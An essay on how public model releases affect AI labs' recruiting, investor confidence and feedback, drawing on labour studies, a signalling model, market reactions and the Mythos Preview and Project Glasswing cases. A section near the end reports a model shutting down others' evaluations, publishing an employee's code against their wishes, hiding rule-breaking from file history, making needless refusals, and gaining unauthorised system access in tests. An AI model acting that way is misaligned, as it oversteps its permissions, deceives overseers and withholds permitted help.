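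Scientists also differ in how much they value publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in the opportunity to publish. Many required little extra pay to give up publishing, and some regarded it as a burden. A secretive firm could hire these scientists cheaply, but abler scientists tended to care more about publishing. Sauermann and Roach concluded that firms were unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. The leading AI labs are a partial counterexample, because they hire top researchers while keeping their most valuable methods secret, although they pay far more than biology firms do.

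Some companies compromise by publishing research they can reveal without much commercial harm. Ahmed's *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research* combines data on 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications. He found that when companies needed to hire AI specialists, they published more AI papers, mostly in the fields where they were hiring, but these papers were less commercially valuable. To test whether hiring needs caused the change in publishing, he used differences in firms' exposure to AI, which affected their demand for specialists but, he argues, did not directly affect how much they published. If he is right about that, this is causal evidence that companies publish in order to recruit and that they are selective about what they publish.

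### What an accepted paper does for a career

The causal evidence on how AI companies find researchers is stronger. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. ICLR publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. When two papers have similar scores, luck plays a large part in which one is accepted, so the economists could compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores and careers.

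Having a paper accepted at the conference raised a researcher's chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Companies apparently notice good papers and recruit their authors. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, who also became 10 points more likely to move to one of the conference's sponsors within three years.

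Five years after moving, researchers at the six companies had cut their published output by about 57% relative to those who took tenure-track university jobs. This second comparison is weaker, since people who choose industry may have planned to publish less anyway. It still suggests that many good researchers will accept publishing less. One reason is money. Dinlersoz, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records and found that the top 1% in industry earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, five times the gap in 2001.

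The ICLR result also implies that secrecy helps a lab keep its researchers but can make it harder to recruit new ones. Rivals have more trouble finding researchers who can't publish, but some candidates will foresee this and worry about having nothing to show their next employer. A successful public model can partly replace the missing papers, because recruiters soon find out who worked on it. Staff at a lab that neither publishes nor releases models would have only private recommendations.

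All six companies in the study (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) were already famous, and most of the moves happened before ChatGPT existed. The study therefore can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic recruits better because of its products.

### Who stays and who leaves

More recent figures cover these labs, but they are all correlational. The best known come from SignalFire (2025), a report by a venture capital firm that also promotes the firm's own career-tracking system. It measures retention as the share of employees hired at least two years earlier who were still at the company at the end of their second year. According to Dataconomy, Anthropic kept 80%, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

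OpenAI, the lab with the most famous product, had a lower retention rate than both Anthropic and DeepMind. Anthropic's figure is also weak evidence that releases help labs recruit. SignalFire published its report in May 2025, so the people it counted had joined by about spring 2023. Anthropic first released Claude in March of that year, which means most of them had chosen the company before it had a public product. The product can't have attracted them, though it may have helped to keep them.

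SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor (Fortune, 2025). Claude was much less widely used than ChatGPT at the time, so popularity with the public doesn't explain Anthropic's advantage, but Claude's standing among programmers might.

By 2026 the contrast with DeepMind was sharper. Nolan drew on the British firm Zeki Data's analysis of public information about 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of these companies' hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people worldwide for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. In 2025 the ratio of hires to departures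 was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic.

These ratios are a weaker measure of loyalty than they appear, because they also depend on how fast each lab hires. Suppose two labs each have 1,000 researchers and lose 100 a year. If one hires 200 and the other hires 1,200, their ratios are 2 to 1 and 12 to 1, although their researchers are equally likely to leave. Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, compared with 27% at DeepMind, so Anthropic would have a higher ratio even if its staff were no more loyal.

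Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that DeepMind's decline coincided with stricter rules on publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI. Researchers found it harder to publish work that revealed weaknesses in Google's products or commercially useful techniques. This is the best recent example of publication limits apparently driving researchers away, but much else changed in the same period. Current and former staff also mentioned rivals' cash offers, shares in companies that had not yet gone public, low morale, and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

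Secrecy also seems unlikely to be the main reason people left, given where they went. Over twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A university would have been a better choice for someone who left mainly to publish freely.

Some DeepMind staff objected to the product work itself. A former engineer told Nolan that people who had joined before 2023 expected a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". DeepMind reassigned most of the scientists behind AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, some of them to work related to Gemini. The AlphaFold 2 paper had 29 authors, 13 of whom have now left the company. A lab can therefore lose researchers because of the work that releasing frontier models requires. But others left too. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6%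 of new arrivals.

### What Meta bought in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to recruit researchers mainly with money. According to OODA Loop, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally approached leading researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple for its new Superintelligence Labs. Although Meta already had a chatbot and widely used open models, it still had to offer very high pay. Its first recruits joined about nine months before it launched Muse Spark.

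Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to match Meta's offers. He considered matching them unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta hadn't approached, and he said his staff were staying anyway. He had an interest in saying so, but the retention figures from earlier that year fit his account.

Meta's high pay attracted researchers, and a year later the company was still the second most common destination for those leaving DeepMind. But several of its most sought-after recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Such departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain. These are anecdotes about a few prominent people, but they suggest that researchers who move for high pay may not stay.

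Other motives are difficult to separate from pay. Top researchers told Axios they care about computing power, influence over what the lab builds, and freedom to pursue their own technical ideas. Some also wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before an initial public offering, when a company first sells shares on the stock market. Others were hurrying to earn as much as possible before AI could do more of their work. Amodei has worried that new recruits were joining Anthropic for the money rather than its mission, a source told Axios.

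Shares may do less to attract and keep researchers at Anthropic after its IPO, which *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said was due on 19 November. New recruits can no longer join before the listing, and earlier ones will eventually be able to sell their shares and leave. If hiring becomes harder while Claude remains just as successful, that would suggest that the prospect of a listing mattered more to hiring than the product did.

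### Hiring before there is a product

Labs that hired well without a release are a better test of whether releases are necessary for recruiting. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心, reports that the company published no research and sold nothing for two years. It nevertheless had a team of about 50 by July 2025.

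Gross, then the company's chief executive, left for Meta in 2025, and Sutskever took over the job. A year later the company still had no revenue and no plans to sell products soon, according to 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注* (2026). Only 33 people on LinkedIn listed it as their employer, but staff at a secretive company may not list their jobs there, and the founders had said from the start that they wanted a small team.

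Safe Superintelligence has found another way to show candidates that it will have computing power. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported on a deal the company announced in July 2026, under which it expects to increase its computing power tenfold within a year. In late August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company might be about to launch its first model.

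Thinking Machines Lab began in a similar way in February 2025. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, recruited John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to Anthropic six months earlier, and Lilian Weng, another former OpenAI researcher. The company raised $2 billion within months and now has about 100 employees and a flagship model, Inkling, with published weights. But in July 2026 Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She said the role was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI.

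Famous researchers continue to use their reputations to found labs. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on game-playing AI, left to start Ineffable Intelligence. Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop with three colleagues in August 2026. Hurd told Nolan that departing founders often bring friends with them, which lets them recruit without a product.

These cases are anecdotes, and they overrepresent founders who succeeded, because unknown researchers who fail to hire anyone get little coverage. They show that a lab can hire a few dozen excellent people without a release, but not that it could hire thousands that way. A famous founder can personally persuade former colleagues, but has no such connection to most of the engineers a large lab needs.

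For a lab of that size, products probably help recruiting mainly by bringing in income for salaries and the computing power researchers want for their experiments. DeepSeek's open models made the Chinese lab famous around the world in 2025, but its junior researchers still earn only about half as much as their counterparts at OpenAI and Anthropic, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Epoch AI suspects that pay is part of the reason most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay, though its evidence on where they would prefer to work is anecdotal. A lab that could pay for salaries and processors in some other way might lose few recruits by keeping its newest model in-house, particularly if it still sold an older one.

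### When only staff can use the best model

Keeping a model in-house could even help with hiring. If a lab's strongest model speeds up research and nobody outside can use it, ambitious researchers have a new reason to join.

Private models give a lab a smaller recruiting advantage than productivity figures such as Anthropic's for Mythos Preview suggest, because researchers elsewhere can use public models. If the best public model tripled a researcher's output and the private one quadrupled it, joining the lab would raise that person's output by a third. Someone at OpenAI already has access to OpenAI's unreleased models, so Anthropic's would attract them less than they would attract a professor or someone at a small start-up. Withholding models is therefore more likely to draw researchers away from universities and small labs than to determine which of the largest labs they work for.

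When a lab releases a model, its employees lose the advantage of early access to it. If the lab releases each model after six months, a new employee is never more than six months ahead of the public. If it never releases a model, the gap can keep growing, at least until a rival releases one as good. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that running more of the best AI in their own research helped leading labs perhaps noticeably but not yet decisively, and expected that to change within a few years.

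So far, people have mostly argued that access to unreleased models draws researchers to a lab, rather than observed it. The researchers who spoke to Axios named computing power, influence and technical freedom, but not access to unreleased models. Weng's return to OpenAI is the closest case. According to The Information, she rejoined to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors. That work would be easier with a frontier lab's best models and processors, but she hasn't publicly said that she returned for access to them.

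Access is also an uncertain perk. OpenAI's employees temporarily lost access to its long-running model, and a lab that worries about theft may let only a few teams use its best system. Candidates also have to know the model exists and believe it is good. The lab could let them try it during interviews under a confidentiality agreement, or publish some of its results.

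## Release as evidence for investors and partners

Like job candidates, investors can't inspect a lab's best model, and they have far more money at stake. Every lab that needs capital also has a reason to exaggerate how good its model is. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a commentary on the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public. To pay for that, Anthropic has to persuade outsiders that its future models will be worth buying, and a public release is one way to do so.

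### When a launch is convincing

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when a costly signal is convincing. His example was education. Employers can't observe how able an applicant is, but if studying is harder for less able people, a degree can reveal ability even if the courses teach nothing useful. For this to work, the costs have to fall in the right order. If *V* is what a lab gains by convincing investors that it is strong, and *c* is what a release costs it, a release separates strong labs from weak ones when

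$$c_{\text{strong}} < V < c_{\text{weak}}.$$

Suppose investors offer better terms to a lab they consider strong, and those terms are worth $5 billion to its owners. Releasing a model costs a strong lab $2 billion net of sales, because it takes processors away from research and helps rivals. A weak lab would have to fake its results. It could run its model dozens of times on each question, pick the best answer and sell the service at a loss, which might cost it $8 billion. The strong lab would gain $3 billion by releasing and the weak one would lose $3 billion, so only the strong lab releases. A polished video of a model at work might cost either lab $1 million, so both would make one and investors couldn't tell from it which lab was strong.

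If investors become so enthusiastic that *V* rises to $9 billion, the weak lab gains $1 billion by faking, and a launch stops being good evidence. Launches may therefore be least informative to investors during a boom. The condition also fails when a strong lab gives up too much by releasing its model. If keeping the model to itself were worth another $4 billion, a release would cost the strong lab $6 billion, and it would not launch. Exclusive use of a weak model is worth little, so this cost falls mainly on strong labs, which is the opposite of what Spence's condition requires.

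Investors also have an opinion of a lab before it launches anything. Let *q* be the probability they would give to the lab being strong if it didn't release this model. If their terms improve in proportion to their confidence, the release is worthwhile as a signal only when

$$(1-q)V > c.$$

With the original numbers, an unknown lab with a *q* of 0.1 gains $4.5 billion for a cost of $2 billion. An established lab with a *q* of 0.9 gains only $0.5 billion, so it would lose $1.5 billion by releasing a model just to impress investors. This calculation assumes that investors don't treat silence as bad news, which is more plausible if the delay is a few months than if it is several years.

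### What outsiders can check

Once a model is on sale, outsiders can test it themselves, decide whether to pay for it and see whether its developer can meet demand. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a paper by an economist at Italy's central bank, describes how this worked for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot charged roughly half as much per token as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model, so it was only 29% cheaper than Sol in standard tests by the research firm Artificial Analysis. It was also the slowest of the six models that Taboga compared. Moonshot then had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity, which a demonstration would not have revealed.

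Sales are good evidence that a product is useful, but they are weaker evidence about the model inside it. Taboga cites a study of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can easily switch between models. In mid-2025, OpenRouter's customers sent about 80% of their tokens to closed models, although these cost several times as much as open ones that performed nearly as well. Taboga thinks they were paying partly for reliability and to avoid the trouble of switching. By July 2026, however, closed models from the four leading US labs handled only 23% of the traffic.

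A release also can't show how a developer made its model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of extracting some 16 million exchanges from Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that K3's training included such data. Distillation therefore matters to an investor who wants to know whether a lab can produce its next model unaided, and Taboga gives a reason to look at long tasks. If a copied model has a 1% chance of departing from its teacher's behaviour at each step, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10% over ten steps and 87% over 200. Once off course, the copy has no training in how to recover, because its training data covered only the path its teacher took. K3 came second on a test of long office projects, which is some evidence that copying doesn't explain all of its ability.

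A public model also doesn't show how strong its developer's private models are. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. An investor who judged either lab by its public models would underestimate it, perhaps badly.

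Investors nevertheless have to care about what customers can buy, which can hurt a lab. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its own standards. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to the poor reception of its public models. People disliked several versions of Claude Opus, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Prediction markets marked Anthropic down by about 4% on the news. In August, an unreleased Claude model had made a substantial advance on one of the most famous problems in mathematics, but the model wasn't for sale, so it added nothing to revenue.

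### Share prices after two Chinese releases

To see how investors respond to a launch, Taboga compared Kimi K3 with DeepSeek R1, the Chinese model that alarmed Western investors in January 2025. He measured the change in prices between the market's close on the first and last days of a short window around each reaction:

| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
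| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| Zhipu AI | – | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |

The broad indices fell by almost the same amount after the DeepSeek and K3 releases, but different companies suffered. DeepSeek had reported very low training costs and charged far less than its Western rivals, so investors expected labs to need fewer chips, and Nvidia's shares fell most. Moonshot priced K3 like other frontier models. K3's release was bad news mainly for companies like Moonshot, such as Zhipu AI, which until then had the highest-scoring open model. Alibaba also develops AI models but has many other businesses, and its shares hardly moved.

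DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, but most of the price changes came four to seven days later, after adoption figures and independent analyses had circulated. This suggests that investors responded more to what outsiders found once they had the model than to DeepSeek's announcement. The reaction to K3 was almost immediate, so the pattern isn't general.

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was publicly traded, so these prices show how a release affected other companies. The nearest evidence of a reward for the developer is that, within days of launching K3, Moonshot was reportedly seeking a Hong Kong stock-market listing at a valuation of about $30 billion, around a hundred times its annual recurring revenue. Moonshot may also have benefited indirectly from its competitors' losses, since a company whose shares have fallen by a third will find it harder to raise money.

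Taboga doesn't claim that the releases caused these movements. Companies were reporting earnings in both windows, and in July 2026 investors were also reassessing semiconductor companies while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. Such events could have exaggerated a release's effect or hidden part of it. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from thinly traded futures on cryptocurrency exchanges. Two well-known episodes also can't show how investors respond to the ordinary launches that labs make frequently.

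### When the government delays a launch

In June 2026, after forcing Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called this "hugely bearish" and said it would create "re-rating pressure", meaning that investors might value the labs less highly. Mark Pincus, an investor in both companies, supported clear regulation but complained that the rules kept changing.

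These investors don't seem to have doubted that the models were good. In Spence's terms, a delay imposed from outside reveals little about quality, since even a strong lab has no choice about it. If a government considers a model too dangerous to sell, investors may even think the model is more powerful. Kedrosky was more likely worried that income would arrive late or never. A lab that delayed a model voluntarily would worry investors for the same reason, and some might also suspect that the model had disappointed its developers.

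Kedrosky's comment was one person's prediction, and it poorly predicted how much Anthropic could raise. Five months later, the company raised a record $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Both companies had started selling the delayed models by then, so the listing doesn't show what effect a permanent ban would have had.

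### Raising money without a product

Some labs have raised billions of dollars before releasing anything. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion the following spring at a $32 billion valuation. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in 2025 before it had a product. Investors had no model from either company to evaluate, but they knew the founders' work at OpenAI.

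In the notation above, the founders started with a high *q*, partly because of earlier public work, including papers and products that OpenAI had released. These cases show that the public evidence investors rely on needn't be about the new model, or even about the same company, but not that investors can do without such evidence altogether. Someone with no such record would probably have had to build something first.

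No company has yet raised enough on reputation alone to pay for computing on the scale of the largest labs. The two start-ups together raised about $5 billion this way, roughly 6% of what Anthropic's listing raised. Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the listing and still had $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. If it had also received all the proceeds of the listing, its cash would have covered little more than a quarter of its computing commitments, before counting anything that automated research may add to them. It needs customers to pay most of the rest. Its lenders and shareholders will therefore want evidence of sales, which a founder's reputation can't provide. An older model that still sells well could provide some of it.

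### Proofs from models that nobody else can use

A lab can also show what an unreleased model can do by publishing the model's work. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The contest's graders marked DeepMind's answers. OpenAI had former medallists mark its model's proofs, published the proofs, and said it wouldn't release anything that strong for many months. Because outsiders had set the problems, neither lab could pick questions that suited its model. However, readers of the proofs couldn't tell how much computing power it took to produce them.

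Proofs make unusually good signals because they are much easier to check than to find. A weak lab can't buy a proof of a famous open problem, so *c* is practically infinite for this signal. A strong lab that already has the proof can publish it for almost nothing, without serving any customers. Rivals can study the proof and train on it, but they can't query the model that helped write it.

Anthropic did this twice in 2026. In August, its *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that an unreleased Claude model had proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros of a particular function behave as the Riemann hypothesis predicts, up from the previous best of 41.6%. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that has consequences for how prime numbers are spaced. Anthropic published a version of the proof that computers could check, and two outside experts examined the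 paper.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the whole hypothesis, which he had found with an unreleased research version of Claude. In writing it ran to more than 250,000 pages, far too long for anyone to read soon. Alpöge instead published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

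The communities made four checks. Experts in number theory had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was exactly the one stated in Mathlib, which rules out his having proved something easier under the same name. Several proof-checking programs, some written by third parties in different programming languages, accepted the logic. An investor who knows no number theory can rely on these checks without having to trust Anthropic.

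It is harder to tell how much of the work the model did. According to 虎嗅网's *Lean与Mathlib联合确认Anthropic数学家Alpöge的黎曼猜想证明通过形式化验证* (2026), Alpöge said he chose the direction himself and Claude proposed a crucial link in the argument. Torres's digest of the coverage, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), notes that the work took months of expert guidance, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI published in October came from a single prompt. Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026) reports that OpenAI's September result on Navier–Stokes, another famous problem, started a dispute about credit. An investor interested in automated research would want to know how much a model can do without expert guidance.

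Labs can also choose which successes to publish. If a model has a 0.5% chance of solving each of a thousand minor open problems, it will almost certainly solve at least one, and the lab doesn't have to disclose the failures. This selection matters more for a list of obscure theorems than for the Riemann hypothesis, where it matters little because a single proof would be extraordinary however many attempts failed. Proving a theorem also doesn't show that a model can review contracts reliably at a price law firms will pay.

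Anthropic's share price gives little sign that the proof quickly impressed investors. Alpöge published it the day after the shares began trading, which led some people to suspect a commercial motive. He admitted the timing was terrible but denied the motive. The shares had closed their first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell 6% before the market opened on 20 November, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). On 24 November, the second trading day after the Lean communities certified the proof, they were below the offer price.

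Other news makes it impossible to isolate the proof's effect. Mills had reported that morning that many employees considered the strongest internal models too unsafe to release. Shares in two AI cloud companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, also fell 8% that day, as Moadel reported in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026). By 4 December, Anthropic's shares had briefly reached a record $124.17, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026). Investors may already have thought so highly of Claude's abilities that even a spectacular proof could add little, or they may have cared mainly about future sales.

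### What suppliers and corporate customers want

Companies that supply computing power need to know whether a lab will pay its bills. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others and force the company to repay debts early. These terms protect a supplier that has misjudged the lab. Signing them is also some evidence that the lab expects enough customers, because a fixed bill is riskier for a lab that expects few. The evidence is imperfect because a lab that goes bankrupt won't pay the full amount.

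A supplier with a stake in a lab has a further reason to follow its progress. Amazon has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI, Alphabet in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Cloud companies that resell a lab's models can see demand directly, which gives them better evidence than most investors have. But a chip supplier may commit without this evidence. When Nvidia made its agreement with Safe Superintelligence, the lab had no sales, but Nvidia could consider Sutskever's reputation.

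Corporate customers often care more about whom they can hold responsible for a model than about whether it is the most capable. Taboga lists what banks, hospitals, law firms and public authorities require, including records of how a supplier handles data, the right to audit it, control over which country the data are stored in, and a company that accepts legal liability. High benchmark scores don't meet these requirements. Moonshot has acknowledged that K3 can make unexpected decisions when a request is ambiguous, and an earlier Kimi model disclosed one user's résumé to a stranger. A bank would want to know about both problems before connecting the model to customer accounts.

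An established product helps persuade investors and partners because years of serving customers can produce a record of reliability. The product doesn't have to include the developer's newest model. Prospective partners can test that model under a confidentiality agreement, and the demand to join Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme for Mythos Preview, suggests that many would be glad to.

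### What a listed company has to reveal

A lab that sells shares to the public must publish some evidence whether or not it releases a model. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June. Its announcement didn't give the number of shares or their price. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. US law requires such a document to include audited accounts and the main risks to the business. The document is more credible than a launch video because the company is legally liable for misleading statements in it.

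Before the filing came out, PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies for investors, wanted to learn from it who would control Anthropic and whether the company had a credible plan for using several suppliers after 2029. According to the filing's first pages, the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, while a trust with no financial interest can elect most of the directors. Strategic business partners own most of the non-voting shares, so they can supply capital without gaining much formal influence over what Anthropic releases.

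The filing also describes work that outsiders would not otherwise see. It states that Anthropic's models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that misbehaving models could undermine that work. The company also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Mills reports that the company acknowledged its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models, which gives shareholders a reason to ask about its next model.

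No rule requires Anthropic to publish test scores for a model it hasn't released. It must report its finances every quarter and disclose certain major events promptly, but it can usually keep research secret as long as doing so doesn't make its other statements misleading. Shareholders therefore get audited evidence about sales but much less evidence about the models that will produce future sales.

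Being listed also makes it harder to impress investors in private. An unlisted lab can show its best model to a few funds that are considering an investment. A listed company generally can't give important information to selected investors unless it tells everyone or they agree to keep it confidential, and those who agree can't trade on it. Public evidence, such as a launch or a proof, is therefore more valuable to a listed lab. Staff face the same trading restriction. If an unreleased model is good enough to affect the share price, researchers who know about it may have to wait until the company discloses it before selling their shares.

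## Getting the benefits without a full public release

A lab that doesn't want to launch its strongest model can have its own staff use it, offer it to selected partners, or release it later. It can also sell a smaller model trained on the stronger model's answers, or a product that uses the stronger model without letting customers query it directly. Anthropic and OpenAI tried most of these options in 2026, sometimes by choice and sometimes because the US government intervened, so there is some evidence of the benefits each provides.

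### What staff found in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company had seen during training that the model would probably be very capable, so for the first time it delayed wide staff use by 24 hours to run safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes about a dozen kinds of test, including a replay of a week of real requests that employees had made to coding agents. The testers found no evidence that the model had consistent harmful goals, and they recommended going ahead with staff use.

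The worst faults appeared only afterwards, when staff used the model for real work. When a researcher asked it to end one evaluation, it shut down similar ones that other people were running, despite warnings to be careful. It posted another employee's code on a public web page against that person's wishes. In a few cases it broke a rule and tried to hide it, once by keeping its changes out of a file's history. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions, and adjusted the training several times in response.

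The 24-hour tests missed these faults partly because the AI system that ran many of the tests couldn't convincingly imitate very long working sessions. The faults were also rare, and a small group of testers couldn't try as many different things as the whole staff. By Anthropic's estimate, early versions were clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000 responses. At the 200,000 messages a day in the earlier example, staff would see a fault that occurs once in 500,000 responses about every two and a half days. Anthropic also had automated monitors reading the logs, so it didn't depend on employees to notice and report each case.

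Staff also complained about ordinary quality problems, including dense, jargon-filled writing and needless refusals to help with research. Most of these problems had improved by the final version. Small trials with outside partners revealed no serious incidents and no kinds of misbehaviour that Anthropic hadn't already seen. The trials were too small to show what thousands of customers would find, but staff use was clearly a better source than the trials for finding faults in long-running agents.

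### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. The model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to a program's makers, in every major kind of operating system and web browser it was tested on. Attackers could have used it as easily as defenders. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold the model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, compared the decision with OpenAI's initial refusal to release GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had acted out of general caution about a model that turned out to be harmless, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific ability it had already observed.

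Anthropic instead gave the model to selected organisations, which could use it only for cybersecurity. *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits. The full amount would buy 800 billion output tokens, so a limited release can still involve heavy use.

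By 22 May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

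Anthropic learned from these results that fixing flaws had become harder than finding them. It had also scanned open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious bugs to their maintainers. The maintainers had patched 75 of them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details when almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic had already answered part of this criticism in its report, which explains that software companies normally wait up to 90 days before disclosing a flaw, to give users time to update. That is a good reason for secrecy, but outsiders had to take most of the 10,000 flaws on trust. Mozilla's results are better evidence, because Mozilla fixed the flaws in its own browser.

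Glasswing gave Anthropic detailed feedback, but only about security work. A bank that may use the model only for security wouldn't find out if it were bad at drafting loan agreements. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. They brought more varied software, but they too could use the model only for security.

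A lab can test some of the safeguards for a strong model by releasing them with a weaker one. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, which it launched on 16 April. It had experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's hacking ability, and it added automatic blocks on dangerous cybersecurity requests. Anthropic said that what it learned from the blocks would help it release models as strong as Mythos more widely.

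### Fable 5 and the export controls

In its 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release. It then decided that its own were ready, and on 9 June, 105 days after staff began using Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 hands certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. With this arrangement, Anthropic could collect feedback on the stronger model in most subjects while withholding its most dangerous abilities.

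The delay gave Anthropic time to improve those safeguards, and in the last month it doubled the number of people working on them. But Mythos Preview had a successor before the public could use it, and what Anthropic later learned from Fable 5's users came too late to improve Mythos Preview. When a lab replaces its models every few months, a delay that long can take up most of the period in which a particular model's logs are useful.

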